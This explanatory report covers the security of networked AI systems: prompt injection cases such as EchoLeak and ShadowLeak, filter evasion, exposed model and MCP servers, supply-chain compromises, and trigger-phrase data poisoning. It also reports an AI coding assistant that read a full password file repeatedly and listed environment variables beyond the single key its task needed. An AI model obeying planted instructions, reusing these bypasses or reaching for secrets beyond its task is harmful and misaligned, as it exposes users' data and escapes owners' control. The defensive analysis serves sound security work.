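# Securing AI systems that are connected to networks against hacking, data theft and spoofing, and what the law does about it

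## What a networked AI system is and what attackers want from it

A networked AI system is an AI model together with the software, data and equipment that connect it to other computers and to the physical world. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web, a coding tool that runs commands on a programmer's laptop, and a driverless car. Such a system needs all the protection that any other computer needs, and more, because an attacker can also reach the model through whatever it reads or senses.

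*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "AI model" for the parameters that training produces and uses "AI system" for the whole, including sensors, hardware and the rules that programmers write around the model.

The core of the system is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Software on a server runs the weights on a prompt, which is all the text (and sometimes images or sound) that goes into producing one answer. The user types only part of the prompt. The developer usually puts standing instructions in front (the system prompt), and the software may add documents it has looked up through connectors. A connector is software that links a model to an outside service or data source, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for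 such links. The system also stores the owner's files, logs of old conversations and, in many products, a "memory" of the user's preferences that the software copies into later prompts. Some systems have sensors, such as a car's cameras. The whole system depends on servers, which also hold the passwords and access keys that the connectors use.

### When the model can read and act

A model that only answers questions has one likely attacker, the person typing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies such attempts as "direct prompting attacks" in its catalogue of attacks on AI. The attacker typically wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, and the result is text on the attacker's own screen.

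If the developer lets the model read outside content, anyone whose web page or email it reads can write part of its prompt. If the developer also adds tools, software runs the command or sends the message described in the model's output, then puts the result into the next prompt. NIST defines an agent by this loop. More simply, an agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, browsing or running code.

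Reading is dangerous for an AI system because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The user's request, the firm's rules and a stranger's email all arrive as a single run of text, and nothing in the format reliably shows which words the model should follow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission systems for agents, treats data flow and instruction flow as a single category of threat because the two are intertwined for an agent.

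Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attacker who has no access to the model's internals and controls only the web pages, documents or tool outputs it reads. In a direct attack on a chatbot, the attacker is the user, but NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack.

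### The office assistant

A hypothetical mid-sized firm has bought its staff an AI assistant that reads the firm's mail and files, browses the web and can send messages. The assistant's design is close to that of products on the market.

| Part | Data it holds or handles | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, on the vendor's servers | Weights; everything in the current prompt | Produce text, including requests to use a tool |
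| Mail connector | Staff mailboxes, including mail from strangers | Read; send in the employee's name |
| File connector | Contracts, payroll, client records | Read whatever the employee can read |
| Browser | Any public web page | Open any address |
| Memory | Notes on preferences and past tasks | Read and write |
| Server that runs the assistant | Access keys, logs | Carry out the model's tool requests |

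(The assistant has no sensors. For those the driverless car is the better example.)

An employee might ask the system to summarize last quarter's financial documents and email the summary to a colleague. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) opens with nearly the same request. The request goes into the prompt. The model outputs a call to the file connector, and the server runs the call and pastes the documents into the next prompt. The model then writes the summary and outputs a call to the mail connector containing the address and the text, and the server sends the email. If one of the documents contained planted instructions, they would enter the prompt along with the figures, and the mail system would record only an ordinary message from an employee's account.

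Each row of the table is defensible on its own, but the combination is dangerous because a single prompt can hold both a stranger's email and the payroll file while the model can send messages out. Least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires, would remove some of the danger. For example, summarising a document requires no permission to browse. But least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant than to a phone app, because the assistant's job changes with each request. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, an app developer can fix a list of permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things.

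### Control, copies and false belief

One way to sort attacks is by what the attacker gains.

Hacking gives an attacker control over what the system does. The attacker may use a stolen password, a flaw in the server's software or a prompt injection. Attackers can also prepare long in advance by data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears.

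Data thieves take copies and leave the owner with the originals, which is one reason a theft can go unnoticed. Moving data out of a system without permission is usually called exfiltration. For the office assistant, the obvious targets are mail and client records. The model's weights are also a target, although the vendor bears that loss. A rival can also take much of a model's value without accessing its weights by using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but it is illicit when the other model's owner forbids it.

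An attacker who uses spoofing wants the system, or the people who rely on it, to accept something false. The attacker passes off a false signal, input or identity as genuine, for example by forging a sender's address. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered (often slightly) so that a model misreads them, are also a form of spoofing.

NIST instead classifies attacks by whether they break availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth category. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three, so these categories also overlap. Sorting attacks by what the attacker gains is cruder, but it matches what a victim has to establish afterwards.

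A single email can give an attacker all three gains. Researchers at Aim Security showed this with EchoLeak, a flaw they found in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an email that looks like a business request to a human reader, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions passes it as harmless (a false belief). When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search adds the email to the prompt alongside internal documents, and the model follows the email's instructions (control). Its answer includes an image link with confidential text in the address. The employee's software automatically fetches the image through a Microsoft Teams service that the security settings allow, and so sends the text to the attacker's server (copies). The employee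 doesn't have to click anything and would notice a broken image at most, because the email also tells Copilot not to mention the email.

Copilot could not send email by itself. The attacker controlled only the wording of one of its answers, and other software acted on that wording.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, before its publication in June, and knew of no customer who had been attacked with it. Reddy and Gujral therefore slightly overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of someone weaponizing prompt injection to take data from a production system. The idea wasn't new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in the same product that was also exploited by email, though the victim had to click a link, which EchoLeak didn't require. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability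 Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

That paper also covers ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. Visually hidden text in an email led the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The request came from the service's own computers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its browser and device records. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in 100% of repeated controlled tests. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. These can differ greatly, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which one it measures. The ShadowLeak rate counts repeated attempts on one product.

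Any such rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Aim's researchers, for example, reworded the email to pass the filter, switched to a link style that Copilot failed to remove, and found an approved Microsoft address when the browser blocked theirs.

An attacker's control can also outlast the conversation in which they gain it. One of the eleven real cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which the attacker used planted text to write instructions into the app's memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The paper identifies a failure to control where information flowed in all eleven cases.

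### A short history

The weakness is older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that carefully chosen changes to a few pixels could make an image-recognition model give a wrong label, and work from 2014 onwards made such adversarial examples easier to produce. Warnings to policymakers followed, including Comiter (2019), *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. Dempsey (2023), in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, lists others from 2018, 2020 and 2021 but acknowledges that most of this work relied on academic studies, with few real-world attacks. Prompt injection was named in 2022, and a year later Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules. By then companies were connecting models to business data, and Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft's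 Copilot by mid-2024. Agents came into wide use in 2025 and 2026. In May 2026 six security agencies from five countries jointly issued the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of the six, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments.

### Breaking in and tricking

Suppose two thieves want the same client records from the firm. One steals an employee's password, logs in and downloads them. The other sends the employee an email that causes the firm's AI assistant to send the thief the records while answering a question. The firm's loss is the same, but the first thief entered a computer without permission, while the second sent a message to an address that accepts messages from anyone, and the model then worked as its makers had built it.

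Comiter's report was an early attempt to explain this difference to people outside computer science. It compares image-recognition models with the German analysts who, in 1944, mistook inflatable tanks in the south of England for an army. The analysts looked for certain shapes in photographs, so the Allies could deceive them by supplying those shapes, without breaking into German headquarters. A model likewise learns patterns from a finite set of examples, and an attacker can make endless variations that were not among them. The standard example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. Comiter writes that the tape turns the sign into a green light, but in the experiment behind the example, the model read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't touch the car's computer, and there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct.

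Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), three of whom worked on the stop-sign research, acknowledge the example's limits in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* The attack fooled an image classifier, but a whole car might still identify the sign with its laser sensor. The point about repair has held up better. Musser and colleagues note that fixing a weakness inside a model may mean retraining it, which is expensive and sometimes worsens performance on ordinary inputs, so owners may knowingly leave vulnerable systems running. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who can fall for a phishing email, and argues that the rest of the system should stay safe when that happens.

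People in the field disagree about whether AI security needs its own rules. Comiter held that existing cybersecurity tools could not solve the problem and proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for handling card payments. Regulators would make them compulsory for government and high-risk uses and leave them optional elsewhere. Much of the work would come before deployment, so the proposal is an early example of security by design, which means deciding a system's protections when it is designed instead of adding them afterwards. Dempsey assumes that AI security is a branch of cybersecurity and has argued against giving it separate rules.

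EchoLeak supports Comiter's diagnosis and Dempsey's view of defence. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text was not a coding error, and no patch has removed it from language models. But the gap in the link filter was an ordinary bug, and Microsoft could close the leak from its own servers. Comiter also acknowledged some overlap with ordinary security, since a thief who copies a model or its training data can design better ways to trick the model, and ordinary defences make that theft harder.

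The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, depends largely on whether someone gained access without authorisation, and Calo and colleagues were unsure whether it covers tricking a model. A broad reading might cover people who wear make-up to defeat face recognition, as well as researchers who look for such weaknesses in order to report them. Many of these researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a legal or contractual promise not to take legal action against people who test security in good faith.

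## Finding and closing the ways into the software around the model

An attacker with a stolen password can get in through the ordinary software around a model without having to trick the model itself. Such routes are easier to close than those that depend on tricking the model, because people wrote the software and can fix it, restrict it or switch it off. Much of the difficulty is knowing what software is there.

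### Making the list and cutting it down

The work starts with an inventory of every server, connector, key, software package and account that the system depends on. People tend to overlook the tool that checks code before release, the extensions in an employee's browser and the sales software that somebody once linked to the company chat. Each of these gave attackers or researchers a way in during 2026. A useful entry lists the person responsible for the item, the key it uses, what that key permits and the task that needs it.

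Next, the owner marks every point where something from an untrusted party can reach a trusted one. Some are hard to see. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the security firm Manifold found the assistant did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge one and have the assistant read the user's Gmail and calendar. An owner who listed only "browser assistant" in the inventory would have missed this, because the untrusted party was another extension.

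Connectors can hide the same problem. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes connectors that require no password from the caller but log in to the service behind them, such as a database, with a stored key. Anyone who can reach the connector can then use that key's access, even if the database itself is password-protected.

Then the owner removes anything that is no longer needed, such as old test servers, unused keys and the accounts of people who have left. This also leaves fewer servers to patch.

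Least privilege applies to what remains, and where the owner sets the limit matters. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from the security company NordLayer in which a firm's MCP connection appeared to block an AI assistant from internal documentation pages. An employee asked the assistant whether a newly created access key would get around the block, and the key did. The firm had restricted one connection but still let the employee's account create another. A limit on the account or the key, set at the service that holds the data, would have covered both connections.

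### Servers that anyone can use

The most basic failure is a server that accepts requests from anyone. Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own machine, has no built-in password check. A normal installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But the standard setup for its official container image (a ready-made bundle for servers) opens it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same so they can connect from other computers.

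In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many Ollama servers were open to the internet. Every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, they contacted Ollama's usual port on every public IPv4 address (the older and still most common kind of internet address) and counted those that gave a proper Ollama reply. On an average day, 13,254 addresses replied. Over the whole year, 152,137 different addresses did, more than a quarter of them on only one day. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* gives a larger figure, 175,108 hosts, but that is also a running total, over 293 days, and 36% of the hosts appeared in only one observation. The daily count, which rose by 53% over the year to 16,059, is a better measure of how many servers are open now.

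Few of these servers were patched. Xu and colleagues picked five known flaws and tracked the addresses running versions older than the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded. The overall share of outdated servers still fell for most of the flaws. For one flaw that could expose login tokens, the share fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. Such a decline is therefore weak evidence that owners maintain their machines.

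The scan misses servers on other ports or behind a firewall, and it can count one machine several times if its address changes. It would also count decoys, because it recognises a server by its reply.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built four such decoys, with no model behind them, and left them open for 84 days from June to September 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were only queries about which models or software version the server had, and most prompts were trivial, such as small sums that would show whether a model was working. The rest included clear attacks, in which callers tried to install cryptocurrency miners, sent file paths that pointed to cloud passwords and private login keys, or tried to make the server fetch credentials from its own internal network. In 27 requests, the caller tried to plant text begging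 for Bitcoin in a model's instructions. The decoys could only record attempts, so the study doesn't show how many would have worked on a real server.

An owner can't count on being too obscure to find. An analysis published by the SANS Internet Storm Center found scans for MCP servers and AI assistants' configuration files in 14 days of logs from one small web host, even though the host ran no AI software.

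### Connectors without a password

The MCP standard recommends a login method for connectors but does not require it, and the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers with no access control (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 MCP servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted more carefully in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each the opening message of an MCP conversation and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a password. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports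 12,520 open services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had begun collecting only on 24 April, so much of that growth probably reflects the scanner finding services that were already online.

Less is known about what these connectors can do than about how many there are. Censys classified the services by the names of their tools and never ran the tools, so it doesn't know how many work. It classed 1,056 services as database access, 687 as control of a computer and 145 as email or other messages. About 90 advertised a tool with a name like "run_command". One server that seemed to offer a large company's production keys was most likely a decoy.

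Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random selection of open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a firm's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone could query its more than 5,000 records, which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

So the large totals overstate the harm, probably by a lot. But the low average doesn't reduce the risk to a firm that owns the one real database among the test servers. That firm can check whether it is exposed by running the same kind of scan against its own addresses, which costs little.

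Requiring a password doesn't remove every risk either. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 connectors that used OAuth, the common standard by which a user lets one service act on an account at another, and found at least one flaw in the login process of each. These were the servers that the team could fully test, so they are not a random sample. Akamai found old kinds of faults in three database connectors. They included SQL injection, which web developers have known how to prevent for decades and in which a caller enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary input.

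### Flaws that attackers already use

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only when there is evidence that attackers have used it, and US federal civilian agencies must then fix it by a deadline. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between the start of 2026 and 27 November.

At least six of them are in AI tools. Two are in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. Three are in LiteLLM, a gateway through which software can send requests to many models. TheNote's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* covers an SQL injection flaw. Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* covers one that can let a stranger run code on the server. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers a third, from September. The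 sixth is in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging tool, and 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* records its addition on 23 November. Six out of 324 is about 2%. The share would be higher if it included general software that many AI systems use.

A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence of safety. VulnCheck keeps a broader list, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 28 of them in AI products. VulnCheck also set up deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers, where attackers used two flaws that had not reached CISA's catalogue to get in, collect passwords, install cryptocurrency miners and try to move on to other machines.

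However, most published flaws in AI tools are never exploited. The security firm Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the flaws it reviewed in ten AI products, even though it counted published demonstration code and scores that predict exploitation as evidence.

Attackers move fast when they want to exploit a flaw. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempts against Langflow within 20 hours of a detailed advisory published on 17 March 2026, even though nobody had published attack code. Attackers went on to take keys and passwords that opened connected databases. CISA gave agencies until 8 April to fix that flaw. When it added the other Langflow flaw on 5 August, it gave them two days.

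Few firms can patch everything within 20 hours, but a firm can keep a tool like Langflow off the public internet or limit what the tool can do if somebody breaks in. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) offers a little evidence that this helps. A Chinese-speaking attacker used an AI agent to go after more than 460 targets with a mix of automated and manual methods. The agent's first attempts to exploit a Langflow flaw failed because the target's configuration was restrictive. The agent then searched for other flaws, so the restriction blocked one route but didn't end the attack.

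### Anthropic and its suppliers

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post reported the story on 26 October from Cathedral's own account. The fullest retelling, by Inc. Russia, gives this sequence:

1. Cathedral's researchers took part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders for finding flaws. They spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and got nowhere.
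2. They turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. AI agents searched it for flaws and in under 12 hours found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.
3. Cathedral reported the findings to Anthropic and to the software's makers, whose names remain secret.
4. Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the makers had confirmed their fixes.

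The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said nobody had reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, and argued that weak spots in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations.

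Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) remarks that a frightening report is its best advertising. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better with its suppliers.

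Anthropic couldn't have repaired its suppliers' code, and without the details, outsiders can't be sure what would have stopped the intrusion. The control most likely to have worked is limiting each supplier's product to the company data it needs. A sales tool has no obvious need for salaries or researchers' messages. Infobae fairly points out that monitoring can detect an intruder without stopping one. An alarm that automatically suspended the account might have shortened those 12 hours.

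Anthropic says the separation between its office systems and its models held. In July, however, three researchers from Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, starting with a malicious image on the company's public developer forum. According to Infobae, they spent less than $3,000 on AI use.

### LiteLLM and the security scanner

A gateway such as LiteLLM is valuable to a thief because it holds the keys to every model it connects to. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors, Help Net Security reports.

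The trouble probably began one step earlier, with Trivy, a free scanner that developers run to find security flaws in their own software. On 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP took control of Trivy's release process. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and moved the version tags of a Trivy add-on to code that steals passwords. A tag is a label that whoever controls the project can attach to different code, so developers whose automated builds fetched the add-on by its tag downloaded the password-stealing code without changing anything themselves.

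Compromised LiteLLM packages then appeared on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. Help Net Security says the Trivy attack "likely" led to this, presumably because stolen passwords let the attackers publish in LiteLLM's name. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, paused new releases and called in outside investigators. Tom's Hardware reports that the LiteLLM breach led to another at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers, and that outsiders used knowledge from the Mercor breach to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. It also gives a different cause for the LiteLLM breach, repeating an allegation about fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. The two explanations may be compatible if the "credentials" were certificates of good practice. Fake certificates could explain why nobody had noticed weak controls, while the Trivy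 attack would explain how the malicious code got in.

Pinning protects against moved tags by identifying a dependency by a fingerprint computed from its contents. If the contents change, the fingerprint no longer matches and the build stops. Pinning doesn't help someone who upgrades to a malicious release on the day it comes out. Waiting a few days before installing new versions helps, because other people usually discover the problem first.

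But waiting is risky, since attackers needed only 20 hours in the Langflow case. The sensible compromise is to install fixes for known, reachable flaws at once and let routine updates wait. A firm that has already taken its servers off the public internet will need these urgent fixes less often.

### The coding assistant and the password file

In the other NordLayer case, which involved no attacker, a quality-assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for the one access key it needed to reach the code. The file also held production passwords, a login token for the personnel system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

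The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When the file was missing from one fresh copy of the project, the assistant listed all the computer's environment variables, which are settings shared by programs that often include passwords, and exposed more passwords. The assistant then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

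TechRadar's only source for the article is NordLayer, which sells products to prevent this. Nothing in the article suggests that a thief obtained the passwords, but they did end up in another company's systems, so replacing them was the right advice.

Giving the assistant access to only the key it needed would have prevented most of the damage. The other secrets should have been in a vault, a program that stores passwords and releases each one only to an approved user or task. Telling the assistant to ignore the other lines in the file would have been a much weaker protection, because software copied the whole file into the prompt before the model could follow that instruction.

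### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning belongs with these cases because training data also comes from strangers. A model's developer collects billions of web pages, much as a programmer installs packages, and the firm that later buys access to the model can't inspect those pages. If the firm trains the model further on its own documents, it adds a second place where somebody could plant material.

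In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the usual assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random words. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

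A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the smallest on about 12 billion, so the 250 documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training data, about 0.00016% of the text. If the attack had depended on that share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed roughly 5,400 for the largest.

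This result is worrying because almost anyone can write 250 web pages, but it is narrower than many headlines suggested. Gibberish is harmless and very simple to teach. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model send out files or write insecure code on command, which is what an attacker would want. In smaller tests in the same paper, a trigger made an already trained model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But those tests poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, and outsiders normally have less access to fine-tuning data than to the open web. The models trained from scratch were also far smaller than today's leading ones and had not gone through safety training, which might weaken a planted behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters.

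The defences are the same as for any supply chain. The owner can record where models and training documents came from, limit who may add to them and compare a downloaded model's fingerprint with the publisher's. Comparing fingerprints catches a model that has been substituted for the official one. On Elzer and colleagues' decoys, callers made 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an existing official one. The comparison doesn't catch poisoning that happened before the publisher released the model, and tests are unlikely to find it unless the tester happens to use the trigger. The owner therefore also has to restrict the model's permissions to limit what it could do if it misbehaved.

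### Cutting the office assistant's permissions

The hypothetical firm installed its AI assistant in a hurry. The server holds one key to every mailbox and another to every folder, and its browser can visit any address. The keys never expire and work from any computer.

The inventory takes an afternoon. Most requests turn out to be for summaries of mail and client documents, so the firm removes the browser and offers web research through a separate assistant that has no access to mail or files. It also replaces the shared keys with one set per employee. The new file key gives the assistant read-only access to the client folders that the employee's team uses and no access to payroll. The new mail key lets it read one mailbox and save drafts but not send them, so the employee has to send each one. All connector keys expire after an hour and work only from the assistant's server.

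| What the thief steals | Reach before the cuts | Reach after the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail key | Every mailbox, to read and to send, until somebody notices | One mailbox, to read and to write drafts, for up to an hour and only from the server |
| File key | Every folder, including payroll | One team's client folders, to read, under the same limits |
| Key to the model vendor's service | Unlimited use at the firm's expense | Use up to a spending cap |
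| An employee's own password | Whatever that employee can open | The same, unless the login also requires a second proof of identity |
| Administrator's login to the server | Everything | Still everything, because the server can request new keys for every employee |

The cuts help most when only a key leaks, as in the coding assistant's case, because a key that a thief finds in an old log will probably have expired. The cuts help least when someone takes over the server, so the firm should put its remaining effort into protecting it. The server should have no public address, few administrators, quick patches and an alarm that suspends access automatically.

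The assistant can't summarise documents it can't read, so its file key must still give access to the client records. For the same reason, a stranger's email can still enter the prompt alongside those records. None of these cuts affects which of the two the model treats as instructions.

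## Keeping planted instructions from taking control

The office assistant's server joins the firm's standing instructions, the employee's question, a stranger's email and the client records into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. It has no separate steps for following instructions and consulting data.

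Developers train models to follow instructions in their prompts, because a model that ignored them would be useless. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. If an employee asks a model to summarize a web page that contains other instructions, the model may well follow those too.

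Developers have tried to restore the boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of the prompt as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. A web page gets the tool label, which ranks below the user label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence and identifies two ways they can fail. A model may mistake the web page for something the user wrote, or it may recognise the page as tool output and obey it anyway. Its answer looks the same in both cases. The paper found that the degree of role confusion predicts which injections succeed, including standard attacks on agents. Attackers can therefore improve their chances by making planted text resemble text from a higher-ranked role. The tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, so they give the model evidence of a text's source but don't enforce how the model treats that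 text.

### Why the repair for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection, the old fault that Akamai found in database connectors, looks like the same problem, because a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's text into its own database command. Programmers can fix this completely with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text only as a value, so if an attacker types a command into a form's name field, the database handles it as a name and doesn't run it.

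Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. But the comparison can mislead, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. An experienced web developer will recognise this as data running as a command and look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in SQL. There is no equivalent, because the model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark which text is data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose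 that separation on a technology that lacks it.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can do the worst thing the model's tools allow. If the owner can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

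David C judges, but does not prove, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The companies with the most to gain from a fix agree with him so far. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from, and Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes it as far from solved. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the model's decisions can work better than fixes to the model, though they make the system somewhat less useful. They belong under security by design.

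### Three conditions for theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content from people the owner doesn't trust, and can send data out. A single connector can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official connector could read the owner's private code and public bug reports, which anyone may file. It could also propose changes to a project in a way that exposed the private code.

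The cuts in the previous section removed some of these conditions from the office assistant, but fewer than it seems.

| Condition | Assistant as first installed | After the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | Every mailbox and folder, including payroll | One mailbox and one team's client folders |
| Untrusted content | Strangers' email, any web page | Strangers' email, documents that clients supplied |
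| A way to send data out | Outgoing email, any web address | No tool for it, but answers may contain links and images, and employees send drafts |

The firm took away the browser and the permission to send email, but data can still get out if the chat window loads outside images, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, or if the employee clicks a planted link. To remove the third condition, the firm also has to stop the chat window from showing outside images and links.

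Removing one of the other conditions also works, where the job permits it. The firm's separate web research assistant reads untrusted pages and can contact any address, but it has no access to mail or files. An attacker could at most learn what the employee typed into it, which is a reason not to paste client names into a search. An assistant that reads only the staff handbook to answer questions sees no untrusted content unless somebody can tamper with the handbook.

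Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An attacker can do other damage even when they are not all met. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to an employee's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the employee's account. An agent that can run commands can also delete files without sending anything.

Even an assistant that can only write summaries can do harm. If the office assistant summarises a supplier's invoice and takes the bank account number from a planted instruction, a firm that pays using that summary sends its money to the attacker, even though no data has left the firm. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, of the security company Forcepoint, tested a summariser on ordinary emails and on emails containing hidden text, having set the criteria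 for success in advance. The hidden text took over the summary every time. The summariser had no defences, so the result is little guide to how often this would happen with a commercial product.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak met all three of Willison's conditions even though Copilot couldn't send email. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* by Ravia (2025), whose team at Aim Security found the flaw.

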